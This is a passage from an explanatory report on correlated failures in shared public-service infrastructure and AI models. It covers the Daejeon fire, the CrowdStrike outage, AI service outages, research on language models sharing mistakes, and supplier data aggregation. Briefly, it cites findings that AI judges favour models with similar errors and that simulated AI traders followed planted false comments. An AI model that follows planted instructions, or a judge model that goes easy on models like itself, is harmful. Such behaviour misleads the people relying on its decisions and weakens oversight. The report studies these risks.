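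This has an exact solution for random networks. If each node has four links on average, a single network's working core shrinks gradually, disappearing when 75% of the nodes have failed. Two dependent networks collapse after an initial loss of only about 39%. Just before that point, about 31% of the nodes still work, and just after it, practically none do. After the same initial damage, about 54% of a single network's nodes would still work. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020), a review of the field, also contrasts the abrupt collapse of dependent networks with the gradual decline of isolated ones.

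Hubs, which are nodes with very many links, make a single network more robust to random failures. But in Buldyrev and colleagues' model of interdependent networks, those with a few large hubs are more fragile, because a hub may depend on a poorly connected, easily isolated node in another network.

Most of the model's assumptions don't hold for real public services. The model has no repairs or spare suppliers, and a node fails as soon as its partner does. It also treats any node cut off from the main cluster as useless, but a hospital that loses its link to a national platform can still treat the patients in its beds. Most importantly, the model assumes that nodes depend on each other. A council needs its cloud supplier, but the supplier doesn't need the council's website, so the website's failure can't cause further damage to the supplier. The result is more relevant to the few services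 that do need each other, such as electricity and telecoms, or a sign-in system and the engineers who must sign in to repair it.

More realistic models can even reverse the conclusion. *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency* (Korkali, Veneman and colleagues, 2014) used data on the 2,383-node Polish power grid to simulate how electricity reroutes when lines fail. The study connected the grid to a communication network that could detect overloaded lines and order cuts in supply or demand before failures spread. It then disabled 5% of the nodes at random under three sets of rules.

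More connections between the power and communication networks made the grid safer when the communication equipment had reliable batteries, and even when local power cuts could disable that equipment. Connections did harm only when losing a communication node immediately shut down the power equipment it served, a design the industry tries to avoid. In the simple model run on the same grid, every extra connection made things worse because the model left out any benefit the connections might have.

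The danger of interdependence therefore depends on what happens to a service when its partner fails. The Polish simulations are a good reason not to estimate a collapse threshold from a map of which services depend on which, though they don't show how a government's tax and benefits systems would behave.

### The Daejeon data centre fire

On 26 September 2025, a lithium battery exploded at the National Information Resources Service in Daejeon, a data centre that hosts much of South Korea's central government computing. The explosion happened during replacement work on the uninterruptible power supply, which was there to keep every system in the building running through a power cut but became a shared cause of failure itself. The fire burned for almost 22 hours.

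The centre housed 647 government systems, according to Asia Business Daily's *Full-Scale Fire Recovery Underway*. The fire damaged 96 of them directly, and staff shut down the other 551 as a precaution. About 85% of the systems were therefore undamaged but stopped because they were in the same centre. Officials later counted 709 disrupted systems.

Lee (2025), in *Recovery from South Korean data centre fire to take longer than expected*, reported an official estimate that the 96 damaged systems would need up to a month. Progress on the whole group was slow. By 11 October, the government had restored 238 of the 709, or 33.6%, as Asia Business Daily's *238 Systems Restored After NIRA Fire* recorded. By noon on 24 October, four weeks after the fire, the total was 481, or 67.8%. Asia Business Daily's *Restoration Rate of Government Network Systems Reaches 67.8%* shows that the most important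 systems came back sooner:

| Grade of importance | Systems disrupted | Restored by 24 October |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (highest) | 40 | 85.0% |
| 2 | 68 | 76.5% |
| 3 | 261 | 70.1% |
| 4 | 340 | 62.4% |

Even so, six of the 40 systems in the top grade were still down.

The government had backups, but few of them could take over. Standby servers, which can run a system when the main ones fail, covered only 4.3% of the centre's servers and none of the 96 destroyed systems, according to Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters*. Other systems had copies of their data but no standby servers to run on. The agency said it copied the data of more than 60% of its major systems every day, but a copy only prevents the loss of records, and staff still have to rebuild the service. Asia Business Daily also found that only 352 systems had a remote backup.

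The worst permanent loss was G-Drive, where civil servants stored their working documents. It held 858 terabytes, with up to 30 gigabytes for each official, and had no backup. BEST Magazine's *South Korea data centre fire halts 647 government services* cites an interior ministry source who said that G-Drive was too large to copy and that the other 95 damaged systems had backup data in some form. The same article reports that South Korea runs about 1,600 government systems across three sites, roughly 40% of them in Daejeon. Some services at the other two sites kept running, but those sites could not take over Daejeon's work in real time.

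The national register of infectious diseases was one of the systems that stopped, and it stayed offline until 28 October. The disease control agency took the most urgent reports through a telephone hotline, and within a day it had set up web forms on Naver and Google for the rest. For the main disease groups the agency later checked, the forms had captured 3,913 cases, compared with 4,098 in the restored register. This worked because the forms ran on commercial clouds that did not depend on the burnt building, and because the agency needed only a few facts about each case. Web forms could not have replaced a service that must look up old records.

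### The CrowdStrike update

Systems do not have to be physically connected to fail together, as the outage of July 2024 showed. On 19 July, the American security company CrowdStrike sent out an update to Falcon, its program that watches computers for signs of attack. The update contained a defective file that crashed Windows machines and locked their users out, as the Congressional Research Service's *The July 19th Global IT Outages* explains. The file made Falcon read memory outside its permitted range. Mac and Linux machines were unaffected, and no attacker was involved.

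Microsoft estimated that the update hit 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines (Doan and Day, 2024, *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1%*). ITPro's *Millions of devices bricked and $5.4 billion in losses* reports that the true number was higher, because Microsoft counted only customers who had chosen to share crash reports. The $5.4bn figure is the insurer Parametrix's estimate of losses at America's 500 largest companies, so it excludes public bodies.

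The CrowdStrike outage grounded flights and interrupted critical hospital care, according to *Cyber Resiliency* (2024) from GAO, the US Congress's audit office. The Congressional Research Service's *CrowdStrike IT Outage* (2024) reports that it also affected government agencies and public safety systems. In American state and local government, the outage affected emergency call centres, and public bodies switched to manual working, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Monitoring and Support During the CrowdStrike Falcon Outage*.

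The update affected fewer than 1% of machines but did so much damage because large organisations buy security software for their most important computers, and tend to buy it for the backups too. If an emergency call centre ran Falcon on both its main and backup Windows machines, and both took the update, β was 1 and the backup was useless that morning. A backup running Linux would have kept working. Airlines and hospitals did not have to depend on one another to fail together, so this was an almost pure case of a shared cause, although each stopped service then caused trouble for whoever relied on it.

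Microsoft's Azure cloud also had a disruptive incident the day before, but the Congressional Research Service treats it as separate, so large outages within a day of each other don't necessarily share a cause.

A fire or a faulty update could also disrupt AI services across many organisations. These services run in data centres that need power, cooling and batteries, and a supplier can change a hosted model or the software around it for all its customers at once. The fire and the update described here were not AI failures, and they do not show how often AI services fail. Recovery may well be easier for a hosted model, because the supplier can usually undo a bad change centrally, whereas technicians had to repair many of the crashed Windows machines one at a time.

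### Outages of AI services

Well-documented cases of an AI outage stopping work in a public body are few and small. One of the clearest comes from Aalto, a publicly funded university in Finland. On 27 January 2026, Microsoft's AI services in its Sweden Central region failed for nearly six hours. The failure took down the university's AI assistant and the interface its other programs use to reach AI models, according to Aalto University's *Service outage in Aalto AI Assistant and AI API services*. Both ran only from that region, which the university had chosen partly for its availability. Some customers had trouble for longer. Raudys (2026), in *Azure OpenAI incident (01-27) until today (01-28) still receiving an errors*, a post on Microsoft's support forum, described requests as very slow or failing the next day.

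Microsoft's Copilot had a wider failure on 9 December 2025, when the company warned that a fault might affect any user in Britain or the rest of Europe. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Examines Copilot Outage in Europe* reported that traffic had risen unexpectedly and the service had not added capacity fast enough. British job centres were among the places exposed, because work coaches at the Department for Work and Pensions use Copilot to tailor support for jobseekers, according to Microsoft's *How AI is putting the humanity back into UK public services*. A coach without Copilot can still see a jobseeker and write the notes by hand, which may be why such outages leave so little trace in the public record. They will leave more if departments let AI agents carry out steps that no member of staff is ready to take over.

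Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026), which reviews the company's larger cloud failures, describes an incident that illustrates both processes. At 09:39 UTC on 29 May 2026, Azure OpenAI, which many organisations use to reach OpenAI's models, began to fail across several regions and models. The affected regions and models all relied on one component that distributed incoming requests, and it was running short of memory. Engineers disabled the component worldwide at 12:17, and the service began to recover.

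The service then failed again because another of Microsoft's internal services had been resending requests without an adequate limit, and the extra traffic overloaded the system. Engineers moved that traffic to separate machines at 16:30, and the service was back to normal by 17:05. Unlike the first wave, which came from a shared cause, the second reinforced itself, much like the loop between identity and payments. The failed component's position is also similar to the role of the hubs in Buldyrev and colleagues' model, since a very large service depended on it and few of that service's customers would have known about it.

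On the same day, lightning cut the mains power to several Microsoft data centres in its West US 2 region. Microsoft divides the region into three "availability zones", which it designs to fail separately so that customers can keep a backup in another zone. The generators in all three zones started as planned. Parts of the cooling system then locked off to protect the equipment, and overheating servers shut down in at least one data centre in every zone. Some customers had problems for 22 hours, mainly because staff had to check stored data before bringing it back online.

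A hidden fault in a recent software update caused an earlier failure in the East US region on 24 April. The fault slowed one part of the network's control system and contributed to the failure of the automatic switch to a standby copy. The problem moved between all three zones over almost 12 hours.

Both regional failures show that β between Microsoft's zones is above zero, though two incidents are too few to estimate its size. Microsoft advises using more than one region for critical work. That would have helped in West US 2, but perhaps not with the Azure OpenAI failure on the same day, because that fault crossed regions.

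Sign-in systems are another layer that many services share. The Express Tribune (2026) reported that a fault in Microsoft's user authentication disrupted email, Teams, SharePoint and two security products in September 2026. An AI assistant that reads a department's files and email would be of little use during such a fault, even if its model still worked.

Disruption to AI services seems to be getting more common. Ookla, which tracks outages through user complaints, counted the days on which complaints about ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Copilot exceeded ten times that service's median. Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026) reports six such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026, with Claude accounting for 39 of the 51. But each median covers the whole period of almost 16 months, so a service that gained many users over that time would pass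 the threshold more often towards the end even if it was no less reliable, because each outage would produce more complaints. The count also covers American users in general, not public bodies.

Keeping a second AI supplier in reserve protects a department only if the two suppliers rarely fail together. On the morning of 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all went down. Outages are common, but it is unusual for all three to fail at once, as Walker (2026) noted in *Widespread AI outage underway*.

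Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that the companies gave different explanations. OpenAI blamed a routing error that began at 7:43 a.m. Pacific time and was fixed by 8:17. Anthropic cited an infrastructure problem that ended by 9:16. SpaceXAI, which develops Grok, reported an outage at its computing centre in Memphis and apologised to its "impacted compute partners". It did not name them, but Anthropic may have been one. In June, Constantin's *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (2026) had reported that Anthropic was renting Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre, for $1.25bn a month.

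Nobody has confirmed that the three outages had a common cause, and OpenAI's explanation suggests that its own was separate. Users who lost one chatbot could also have moved to another and overloaded it, although none of the companies said so. But if Claude and Grok did fail because of a problem at the same building, a department that paid for one and kept the other in reserve would have had no backup.

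## Why different AI models make the same mistakes

Experiments suggest that different AI models often make the same mistakes. Many buyers who keep a second AI supplier in case of outages also hope that one model will get right what the other gets wrong, but that only works if the models make different mistakes.

### When a better tool leaves everyone worse off

Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The usual worry is a sudden shock that harms them all at once, like a disease that wipes out every field planted with one variety of crop. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that monoculture can do harm even without a shock. Two employers can both end up with worse staff after switching to the same algorithm, even when it is more accurate than the method each used before.

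In one model of hiring, each employer hires one person from the same pool. Employers choose in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate available. An employer can have its own staff rank the candidates or use a shared algorithm that is somewhat more accurate. The algorithm gives every employer that uses it the same ranking, while staff at different employers make separate mistakes.

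Suppose three candidates are worth 200, 100 and 0 points to an employer. Staff rank the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 59% of the time. The table gives the average value of the person an employer hires. It uses the Mallows model, one of the paper's ranking models, in which a ranking is less likely the more pairs of candidates it puts in the wrong order.

| | Other employer uses its staff | Other employer uses the algorithm |
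|---|---|---|
| Employer uses its staff | 124.1 | 123.0 |
| Employer uses the algorithm | 127.2 | 123.3 |

Each employer does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, so both adopt it. They then average 123.3, less than the 124.1 they would have averaged if both had relied on their own staff.

The loss comes from the second hire. When the best candidate is wrongly last on the shared list, neither employer hires that person, which happens 12.9% of the time. With separate lists, the second employer may notice someone the first overlooked, so the best candidate goes unhired only 11.6% of the time.

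The loss is under 1% here and about 4% in an example from Kleinberg and Raghavan. It disappears if the algorithm is much more accurate than the staff. It also depends on the kind of errors in the rankings. Under one standard ranking model, sharing an algorithm makes no difference, and under another it can help. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts a limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there "seems to not pose a grave risk to the overall welfare".

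The model fits public bodies that compete for the same people, such as hospitals recruiting nurses, but not a benefits office, which loses nothing if the tax office approves a claimant first. When services don't compete, the main worry is that they will all make the same mistake about the same person.

### People whom every system fails

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, call this outcome homogenization, and they measure it as a ratio:

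outcome homogenization = observed rate of people failed by every system ÷ rate expected if failures were independent

If AI systems fail independently, the expected rate at which they all fail the same person is the product of their separate failure rates. For three services that each wrongly refuse 5% of applicants, that is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0125%, or about 12 in 100,000. If all three wrongly refuse the same 1% of applicants, or 1,000 in 100,000, that is 1 ÷ 0.0125 = 80 times the expected rate.

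A higher ratio doesn't always mean more harm, so an auditor also needs to know the number of people affected. If each of the three services cut its wrongful refusals to 1%, but all three refused exactly the same people, the ratio would jump to 10,000. Yet the same number of people as before would be wrongly refused by all three, and far fewer would be wrongly refused by any.

Bommasani and colleagues tested whether systems that share components fail the same people more often. In one dataset, drawn from a US census survey, models predicted whether a person had a job, how the person's income compared with the poverty line, and whether the person had health insurance. The researchers trained these models either on the same records or on separate records from the survey. Across three datasets, sharing records generally increased how often all the models failed the same person, relative to the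 rate expected if their errors were independent, though in some comparisons the difference vanished or reversed. In a set of German credit records, the error rates were almost identical either way, so a check of each model's accuracy would have missed the problem. In the census data, the overlap in failures was much greater for individuals than for racial groups, so an equality audit that only compares groups could miss it too.

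Sharing a foundation model had mixed effects. On image tasks, systems built on one shared model failed the same people less often than systems the researchers trained from scratch. On language tasks, the ratio was highest for the method that left the shared model unchanged. The models were small by today's standards, but the result is a reason not to assume that two departments' tools will make the same mistakes just because they share a foundation model.

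Raghavan has since become less concerned about monoculture. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) conclude that it is less of a problem than its critics suppose, and they doubt that it raises the chance that every decision-maker will exclude the same person.

### Agreement on wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often general-purpose language models, the kind most departments now buy, make the same mistakes. The researchers used models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, one run by the AI company Hugging Face and the other, HELM, by Stanford University. For each pair of models, they took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often the two had picked the same wrong answer. Counting all agreement would have made any two good models look alike, because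 both are usually right.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both are wrong | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Some pairs of models made nearly identical mistakes. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X v3, from the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. A department that bought one to check the other would have gained almost nothing, and would not have learned this from either contract.

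Larger groups of models also share mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, whereas fewer than one such question would have been expected if their errors were independent. A majority vote of the nine was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model.

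*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 maths problems and found 17, or 5.2%, that every model got wrong. Correlations between pairs of models predicted only 2.3%. As with the five services, comparing pairs does not show how often all of them fail together. Because 17 is a small number of problems, the plausible range is wide, from 3.0% to 8.1%. The answer key may also be wrong for a few of them, which would make every correct model look wrong.

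### The risk floor

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) studied decisions that vary in size, whereas a multiple-choice test only records whether an answer is right. Seven language models responded five times to each of 64 trading scenarios, which varied in the gap between a share's price and its fair value, recent price movements and analysts' views. The researchers averaged each model's five responses to each scenario.

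Some agreement between models is welcome, because a sensible trader buys when the price is below fair value. The researchers estimated how strongly each model's trades followed the gap between price and value, and subtracted that part. They then correlated the remainders for all 21 pairs of models. The remainder isn't necessarily a mistake, since it can include a reasonable response to an analyst's view.

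If the remainders were independent, they would cancel out when averaged over many models. When they are correlated, the variance of the average (how widely it scatters) is

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

where N is the number of models, σ² is the variance of one model's remainder and ρ is the average correlation between pairs. The formula comes from squaring the average. This produces N terms that multiply a model's remainder by itself, each worth σ² on average, and N(N − 1) terms that multiply the remainders of two different models, each worth ρσ². Adding these up and dividing by N² gives the formula. Its first part shrinks as N grows. The second part, ρσ², stays the same however many models there are, so it is the risk floor.

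Ross and colleagues found a variance of 0.021 for a single model and a floor of 0.010, which implies an average correlation of about 0.48. With that correlation, the formula gives these values.

| Number of models | Variance with the correlation found | Variance if independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| 2 | 0.016 | 0.011 |
| 4 | 0.013 | 0.005 |
| 8 | 0.011 | 0.003 |
| Unlimited | 0.010 | 0 |

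A second model still helps, because it removes half of the variance that any number of extra models could remove. But variance is a squared quantity, so the typical size of the remaining error falls by only 14%, compared with 29% if the two models were independent. Adding more models can never reduce it by more than 31%.

Kohli used the same arithmetic to calculate that a panel of N models with an average correlation of ρ is equivalent to N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent votes. Nine models with an average correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 2.18 independent votes, and adding more models at that correlation could never raise the number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The trading models were even more alike, and an unlimited number of them would be equivalent to only 2.1 independent ones.

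Ross and colleagues also found higher correlation between more capable models, whether they measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, or with rankings based on users' preferences between chatbots. Each model appears in six of the 21 pairs, so the evidence is weaker than it would be from 21 independent pairs. The floor, ρσ², could also fall despite the higher correlation if more capable models had smaller remainders.

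The researchers simulated a market to test the effects of correlated behaviour. AI traders, all using the same family of models, traded a share with others who bought and sold at random. The share's true value changed twice in 100 rounds. The AI traders saw a fairly accurate estimate of that value, and the more of them there were, the more closely the price followed the true value. Their similar behaviour did no harm here because they were all responding to good information.

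In another set of simulations, every AI trader received eight comments in each round, all claiming that the estimate was 25–30% too high. When all the traders were AI, the price was five to seven times further from the true value than in a market of random traders. When the comments were a harmless mixture, the AI traders still did better than the random ones. The false comments also told the traders to use the lower figure, so the experiment partly tested whether models follow bad instructions. Each market contained only one family of models, so the simulations don't show whether a mixture of families would have coped better. Ross and colleagues expect it would not, because traders of every family would have read the same comments.

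### Whether a different company helps

Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company shared more errors, while Ross and colleagues found no significant effect of a shared provider. These results conflict less than they appear to, because Ross and colleagues had too few pairs of models from the same provider to rule out a moderate effect. They list two models from each of four companies, so only about three of their 21 pairs can have shared a provider. Kim and colleagues had more than 60,000 pairs of models on the Hugging Face leaderboard.

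Both papers found that better models have more correlated errors, and Kim and colleagues' data allow a rough comparison between the influence of accuracy and that of a shared company. On HELM, two models from the same company gave the same wrong answer about 2 percentage points more often than two otherwise similar models from different companies. Two models that were both one standard deviation above average in accuracy did so about 13 points more often than two average ones. On Hugging Face, a shared company mattered more (almost 7 points) than accuracy (5 points). That leaderboard mostly covers models that anyone can download and modify, whereas government departments mostly buy commercial products like those on HELM. A department that replaces one leading model with another may therefore gain little independence.

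Lower correlation also prevents fewer shared mistakes than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models both accept the same false claim. If their error rates are p₁ and p₂ and the correlation between their errors is ρ, that rate is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Among the 15 models tested, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.26 for models from different families and 0.36 for models from the same family. Two models that each accept 10% of false claims would both accept 1% of them if their errors were independent, 3.3% at a correlation of 0.26, and 4.2% at 0.36. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but cutting each model's error rate to 8% would also lower the shared error rate to 3.3%. In the experiments, pairing models from different families reduced shared errors from 9.8% to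 8.9% with one method of reading the models' internal states, but slightly increased them with another.

Shared mistakes matter when a department uses one model to check another, because the check will miss any false claim that both models accept. A model used as a judge may also be biased towards models like itself. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that such judges give higher scores to models whose mistakes resemble their own.

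### How much agreement to expect

Every measure of excess agreement depends on how much agreement one would expect without it. Suppose two models each get 20% of questions wrong. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 4% of questions. Now suppose half of the questions are so easy that neither model misses them, and each model independently has a 40% chance of missing each of the others. Both are then wrong on 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 8% of questions, twice the expected figure, only because the same questions are hard for both.

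In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the two leaderboards, adjusting for the difficulty of each question. Most of the excess agreement shrank sharply, and some of it became slightly negative. Nikhil Garg, who co-wrote this objection, had also helped measure the effect in the paper by Kim and colleagues.

The correction has its own weakness, because it measures a question's difficulty only by how many models get it wrong. When Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone, the models' errors looked almost unrelated, because the method treated any question they all missed as a hard one. The shared errors reappeared when the researchers added models from other companies. This makes strong monoculture the hardest kind to detect. The researchers also proved that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement.

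The paper's conclusions differ between the leaderboards. In the Hugging Face data, some monoculture remained because the models clustered by developer. The HELM data were inconclusive. The paper advises evaluators to justify their choice of models, questions and baseline, and to check whether a result holds under other reasonable baselines.

One way around the problem is to measure difficulty without using the models. Kohli had answers from 100 people to every question and treated a question as harder the more they disagreed. This measure explained only 6.8% of the gap between the nine models' actual accuracy and the accuracy expected if their votes were independent, or 13.5% with a finer scale. But the questions people disagree on aren't always the ones that are hard for a language model.

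The format of the test can also create agreement. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) compared 24 models and found that, apart from overall skill, the largest shared pattern was a preference for certain answer letters. Most of that pattern came from one small model. Such a preference doesn't matter when a model writes to someone about their benefits, but models don't necessarily share fewer mistakes in written answers. When Chen removed the answer options from a set of graduate-level science questions, every model was wrong on 12.7% of them.

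When three services wrongly refuse the same person, the remedy depends on whether their models shared training data or all found the case hard, though the harm to the person is the same. A model with different training might correct errors that come from shared training. If the case is hard for any model, perhaps because the person's records are incomplete, a second supplier will help little and a member of staff needs to look at it. Either way, two suppliers give less protection than they would if their models' errors were independent.

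### From markets and tests to public services

Ross and colleagues call it an open question whether their market results hold in other fields, and nobody has shown that they hold for public services. Some of the mechanism may not carry over. In a market, every trade moves a price that the other traders see. When a benefits office wrongly refuses a claim, the tax office's next decision doesn't change, unless the refusal goes into a record that both use. Mistakes about people don't cancel out either, because wrongly approving one claimant doesn't help another who was wrongly refused. The formula for the floor applies more directly to figures that departments average or add up, such as forecasts of demand.

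If AI assistants in several government departments read the same outdated guidance or the same planted document, they could all make the same mistake, even if different companies supplied them. No experiment has tested this on public services.

The tests closest to government decisions use data about people. Bommasani and colleagues' census tasks resemble the questions a welfare office asks, but the models predicted survey answers and didn't decide claims. Kim and colleagues came closer to a real decision by having 20 language models rate 60 CVs against 30 job descriptions. They then simulated employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 employers chose at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When the employers used a variety of language models, about 20% got none. If they had all used the same model, 75% would have got none, because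 every employer would have interviewed the same quarter.

Variety therefore helped a great deal, though far less than complete independence would have. But twenty perfect judges would also all pick the same quarter of applicants, so some of the 20% may have been unsuitable. In a second simulation, each employer could hire only one person. Employers got the worst staff when they all used one model, and the best when each used a leading model from a different company. Those models had more correlated errors than a random selection, but their greater accuracy more than made up for it.

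Governments may also use AI for forecasts. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to predict the outcomes of 568 real events, in areas such as geopolitics, economics and health. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, and all three overestimated how often the answer would be yes. The correlation exaggerates the models' similarity, because each forecast is compared with the same outcome, so a surprising event makes them all wrong in the same direction. The shared bias towards yes matters more, because averaging the three forecasts would not have removed it.

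### Methods that reduce shared errors

Developers can make models less alike by changing how they train them. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) studied whether several models trained on a single dataset can avoid failing the same person, and found that it depends on why a model fails.

Sometimes a model makes a mistake about a person because of chance in training, such as the random numbers training starts from. Training again with new random numbers can then produce a model that judges that person correctly. For a class of stable training methods, Cohen and colleagues proved that the probability of every model failing decreases exponentially as the number of models grows.

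Retraining on the same data cannot fix a mistake caused by gaps in that data. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 applicants has an unusual but valid kind of document. A random sample of 1,000 records has a 37% chance of containing no such applicant, and every model trained on it may then reject the whole group. With 5,000 records, the chance falls to 0.7%. Cohen and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, only more data can solve this kind of problem. Training each model on separate records also works. If each model has a 10% chance of being wrong about a given person, there is a 0.1% chance that three such models are all wrong. But each model needs its own full-sized dataset, and an agency may not have enough records of rare cases.

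Their results apply to yes-or-no decision systems that an agency trains itself or pays someone to train. A department that rents a foundation model cannot retrain it from scratch, but it can choose which models to combine.

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) presents a way to make that choice. Tieman and Markou collected 38 models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts and compressed the text, as in a zip file. If two models' answers take up less space when compressed together than separately, the answers share patterns. They removed the effects of length and of which characters appear, then used what was left to score how differently each pair of models writes.

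Pairs of models whose writing differed more gave the same wrong answer less often on all ten benchmarks, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy and similarity of meaning. The effect was modest. Groups of five models chosen for their differences gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers under majority vote than equally capable groups. The method needs only the models' answers to ordinary prompts, so a department could use it to compare products before signing a contract.

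## What a shared supplier can see and what an attacker can take

Each new contract gives a shared supplier access to more of a government's information, because it adds another set of records to store, process or maintain. Unlike outages and shared mistakes, this exposure grows even when everything works as intended. The supplier or its staff might learn things from the combined records that no department meant to reveal, and an attacker who broke in could take information from many departments at once.

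### How harmless facts become sensitive together

Suppose two departments each toss a fair coin in private and record the result. The secret is whether the two results match. Someone who sees only one result learns nothing about the secret, because the other coin is equally likely to match it or not, but someone who sees both results knows the answer.

Information theory measures in bits how much one fact reveals about another. Each result alone reveals 0 bits about the match, but the two together reveal 1 bit, which is the whole secret. If each department assessed how much its own record revealed, both would correctly answer zero. The total risk here is greater than the sum of the separate risks, and neither department could discover this by studying its own data more carefully.

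Real records usually reveal a little on their own and much more together. Suppose three departments in a city of a million people hold files with the names removed. One file gives each person's birthday without the year, another gives one of 200 neighbourhoods, and another gives one of 100 occupations. If people are spread evenly, about 2,700 of them share any given birthday, 5,000 share a neighbourhood and 10,000 share an occupation. But there are 365 × 200 × 100 = 7.3 million combinations of the three, so each person has about an 87% chance of being the only one in the city with their combination. Anyone who could link the files, for instance through a common reference number, could single out most of the population.

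The number of combinations to check also grows much faster than the number of datasets. Five datasets can combine in 26 ways, and ten can combine in 1,013. A department that holds only one of the datasets cannot check any of these combinations.

American rules on official secrets address this problem. Under President Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), officials may classify a compilation of unclassified items if it reveals an association or relationship that the separate items do not. That relationship must meet the ordinary standards for classification, which require, among other things, that an authorised official expect its disclosure to damage national security and be able to identify or describe the damage. An earlier order contained the same rule, and the Federation of American Scientists reported that the US Navy had told its classifiers to pay more attention to the rule.

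Officials could easily overuse such a rule, since almost any large collection of records reveals something new. *Classification of Compilations of Information* warns that classification has unavoidable drawbacks and recommends it only for information that needs protection and that officials can keep from an adversary. Protecting a single item is sometimes enough. In the coin example, hiding either result also hides the match. But whoever decides which item to protect has to know what others could combine it with.

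The order also applies to contractors, who must protect any information they produce that seems to need classifying and send it to the responsible agency. The agency then has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. This works only if somebody notices what the combined records reveal, but software can join datasets without anyone looking at every result.

### The Ministry of Defence engineers' claim

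In March 2026, *'It beggars belief'*, an article in the Nerve (Young and Cadwalladr, 2026), reported claims by two anonymous senior systems engineers working with Britain's Ministry of Defence that Palantir could infer secrets in this way, by combining data from different parts of government to generate top secret information. One engineer said Palantir did not need to own the data, because it could build a "rich picture" from metadata (information about data, such as who searched for what and when). The other said that Palantir probably had a complete profile of the whole British population.

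One of them gave a hypothetical example in which a defence supplier sends a parcel with a NATO part number, an address on Diego Garcia (an island in the Indian Ocean with a military base) and an arrival date of 4 April. None of these facts is secret on its own, but together they would reveal to Palantir the secret that a nuclear submarine will be at Diego Garcia on that date.

The example illustrates inference from combined facts well, but it supports only part of the engineers' claim. All three facts are on one parcel, so Palantir would need only delivery records and some knowledge of which parts fit which submarines, not data from any other department. The engineers' larger claim is about a picture built from data on defence, health, roads and power networks. That would take much wider access, and Young and Cadwalladr report no example of it.

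Palantir called the claims "entirely false". Charles Carlson, of its British business, later told Al Jazeera, in an article republished by the Grenada Chronicle, that each customer's system was "contractually, operationally and technically distinct and walled off". He said that the company does not transfer data among customers for its own purposes, and that departments could not legally share data in this way without specific agreements between them. The legal restriction he described applies to departments, but the engineers were worried about what a supplier could do with access it already has.

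The ministry's public answer is mainly about ownership. Luke Pollard, a defence minister, told the House of Commons in January 2026 that all data "used and developed" in Palantir's software would remain the ministry's. He added that the ministry had contractual controls and ran the data system underneath the software. One of the engineers called ownership "almost irrelevant" and compared the assurance to someone reading a secret love letter and promising never to copy it word for word.

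The engineer is right that ownership doesn't stop people learning from what they can see. Pollard's point about control is a better answer, because a ministry that controls the system could limit what Palantir's staff see and log what they do. The public cannot check how far the ministry does either. The data are probably more sensitive than delivery records, since Pollard told MPs in February that Palantir's platforms help support operational planning (Hansard, *Ministry of Defence*, 2026).

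### What the claim would require

Palantir would need to combine information from several customers to infer secrets across departments. It could do this by connecting their systems, by pooling the records it keeps of how they use its software, or through staff who can see customers' data. The US government could also order the company to hand over data, which American officials could then combine themselves.

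#### Connections between customers' systems

No public evidence shows that Palantir has joined different customers' data. NHS bodies say their systems are separate even from one another. Gloucestershire Hospitals' *NHS Federated Data Platform* tells patients that local organisations fully control their own copy of the platform. But the statement still contains the placeholder "insert trust/ICB name", so it is evidently standard wording and not the result of the hospitals' own checks.

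Carlson said that auditors review Palantir's controls and that customers do their own validation with help from the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's security advisers. But Eerke Boiten, a professor of cybersecurity at De Montfort University, told Al Jazeera that "we really wouldn't know" if Palantir were misusing NHS data, although he thought the same was true of Microsoft and Google.

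The Ministry of Defence's contract would at least show what the ministry has forbidden. Amin reported on 12 November 2026 that the contract was still unpublished, although the ministry had said the previous week that a redacted copy would appear "imminently".

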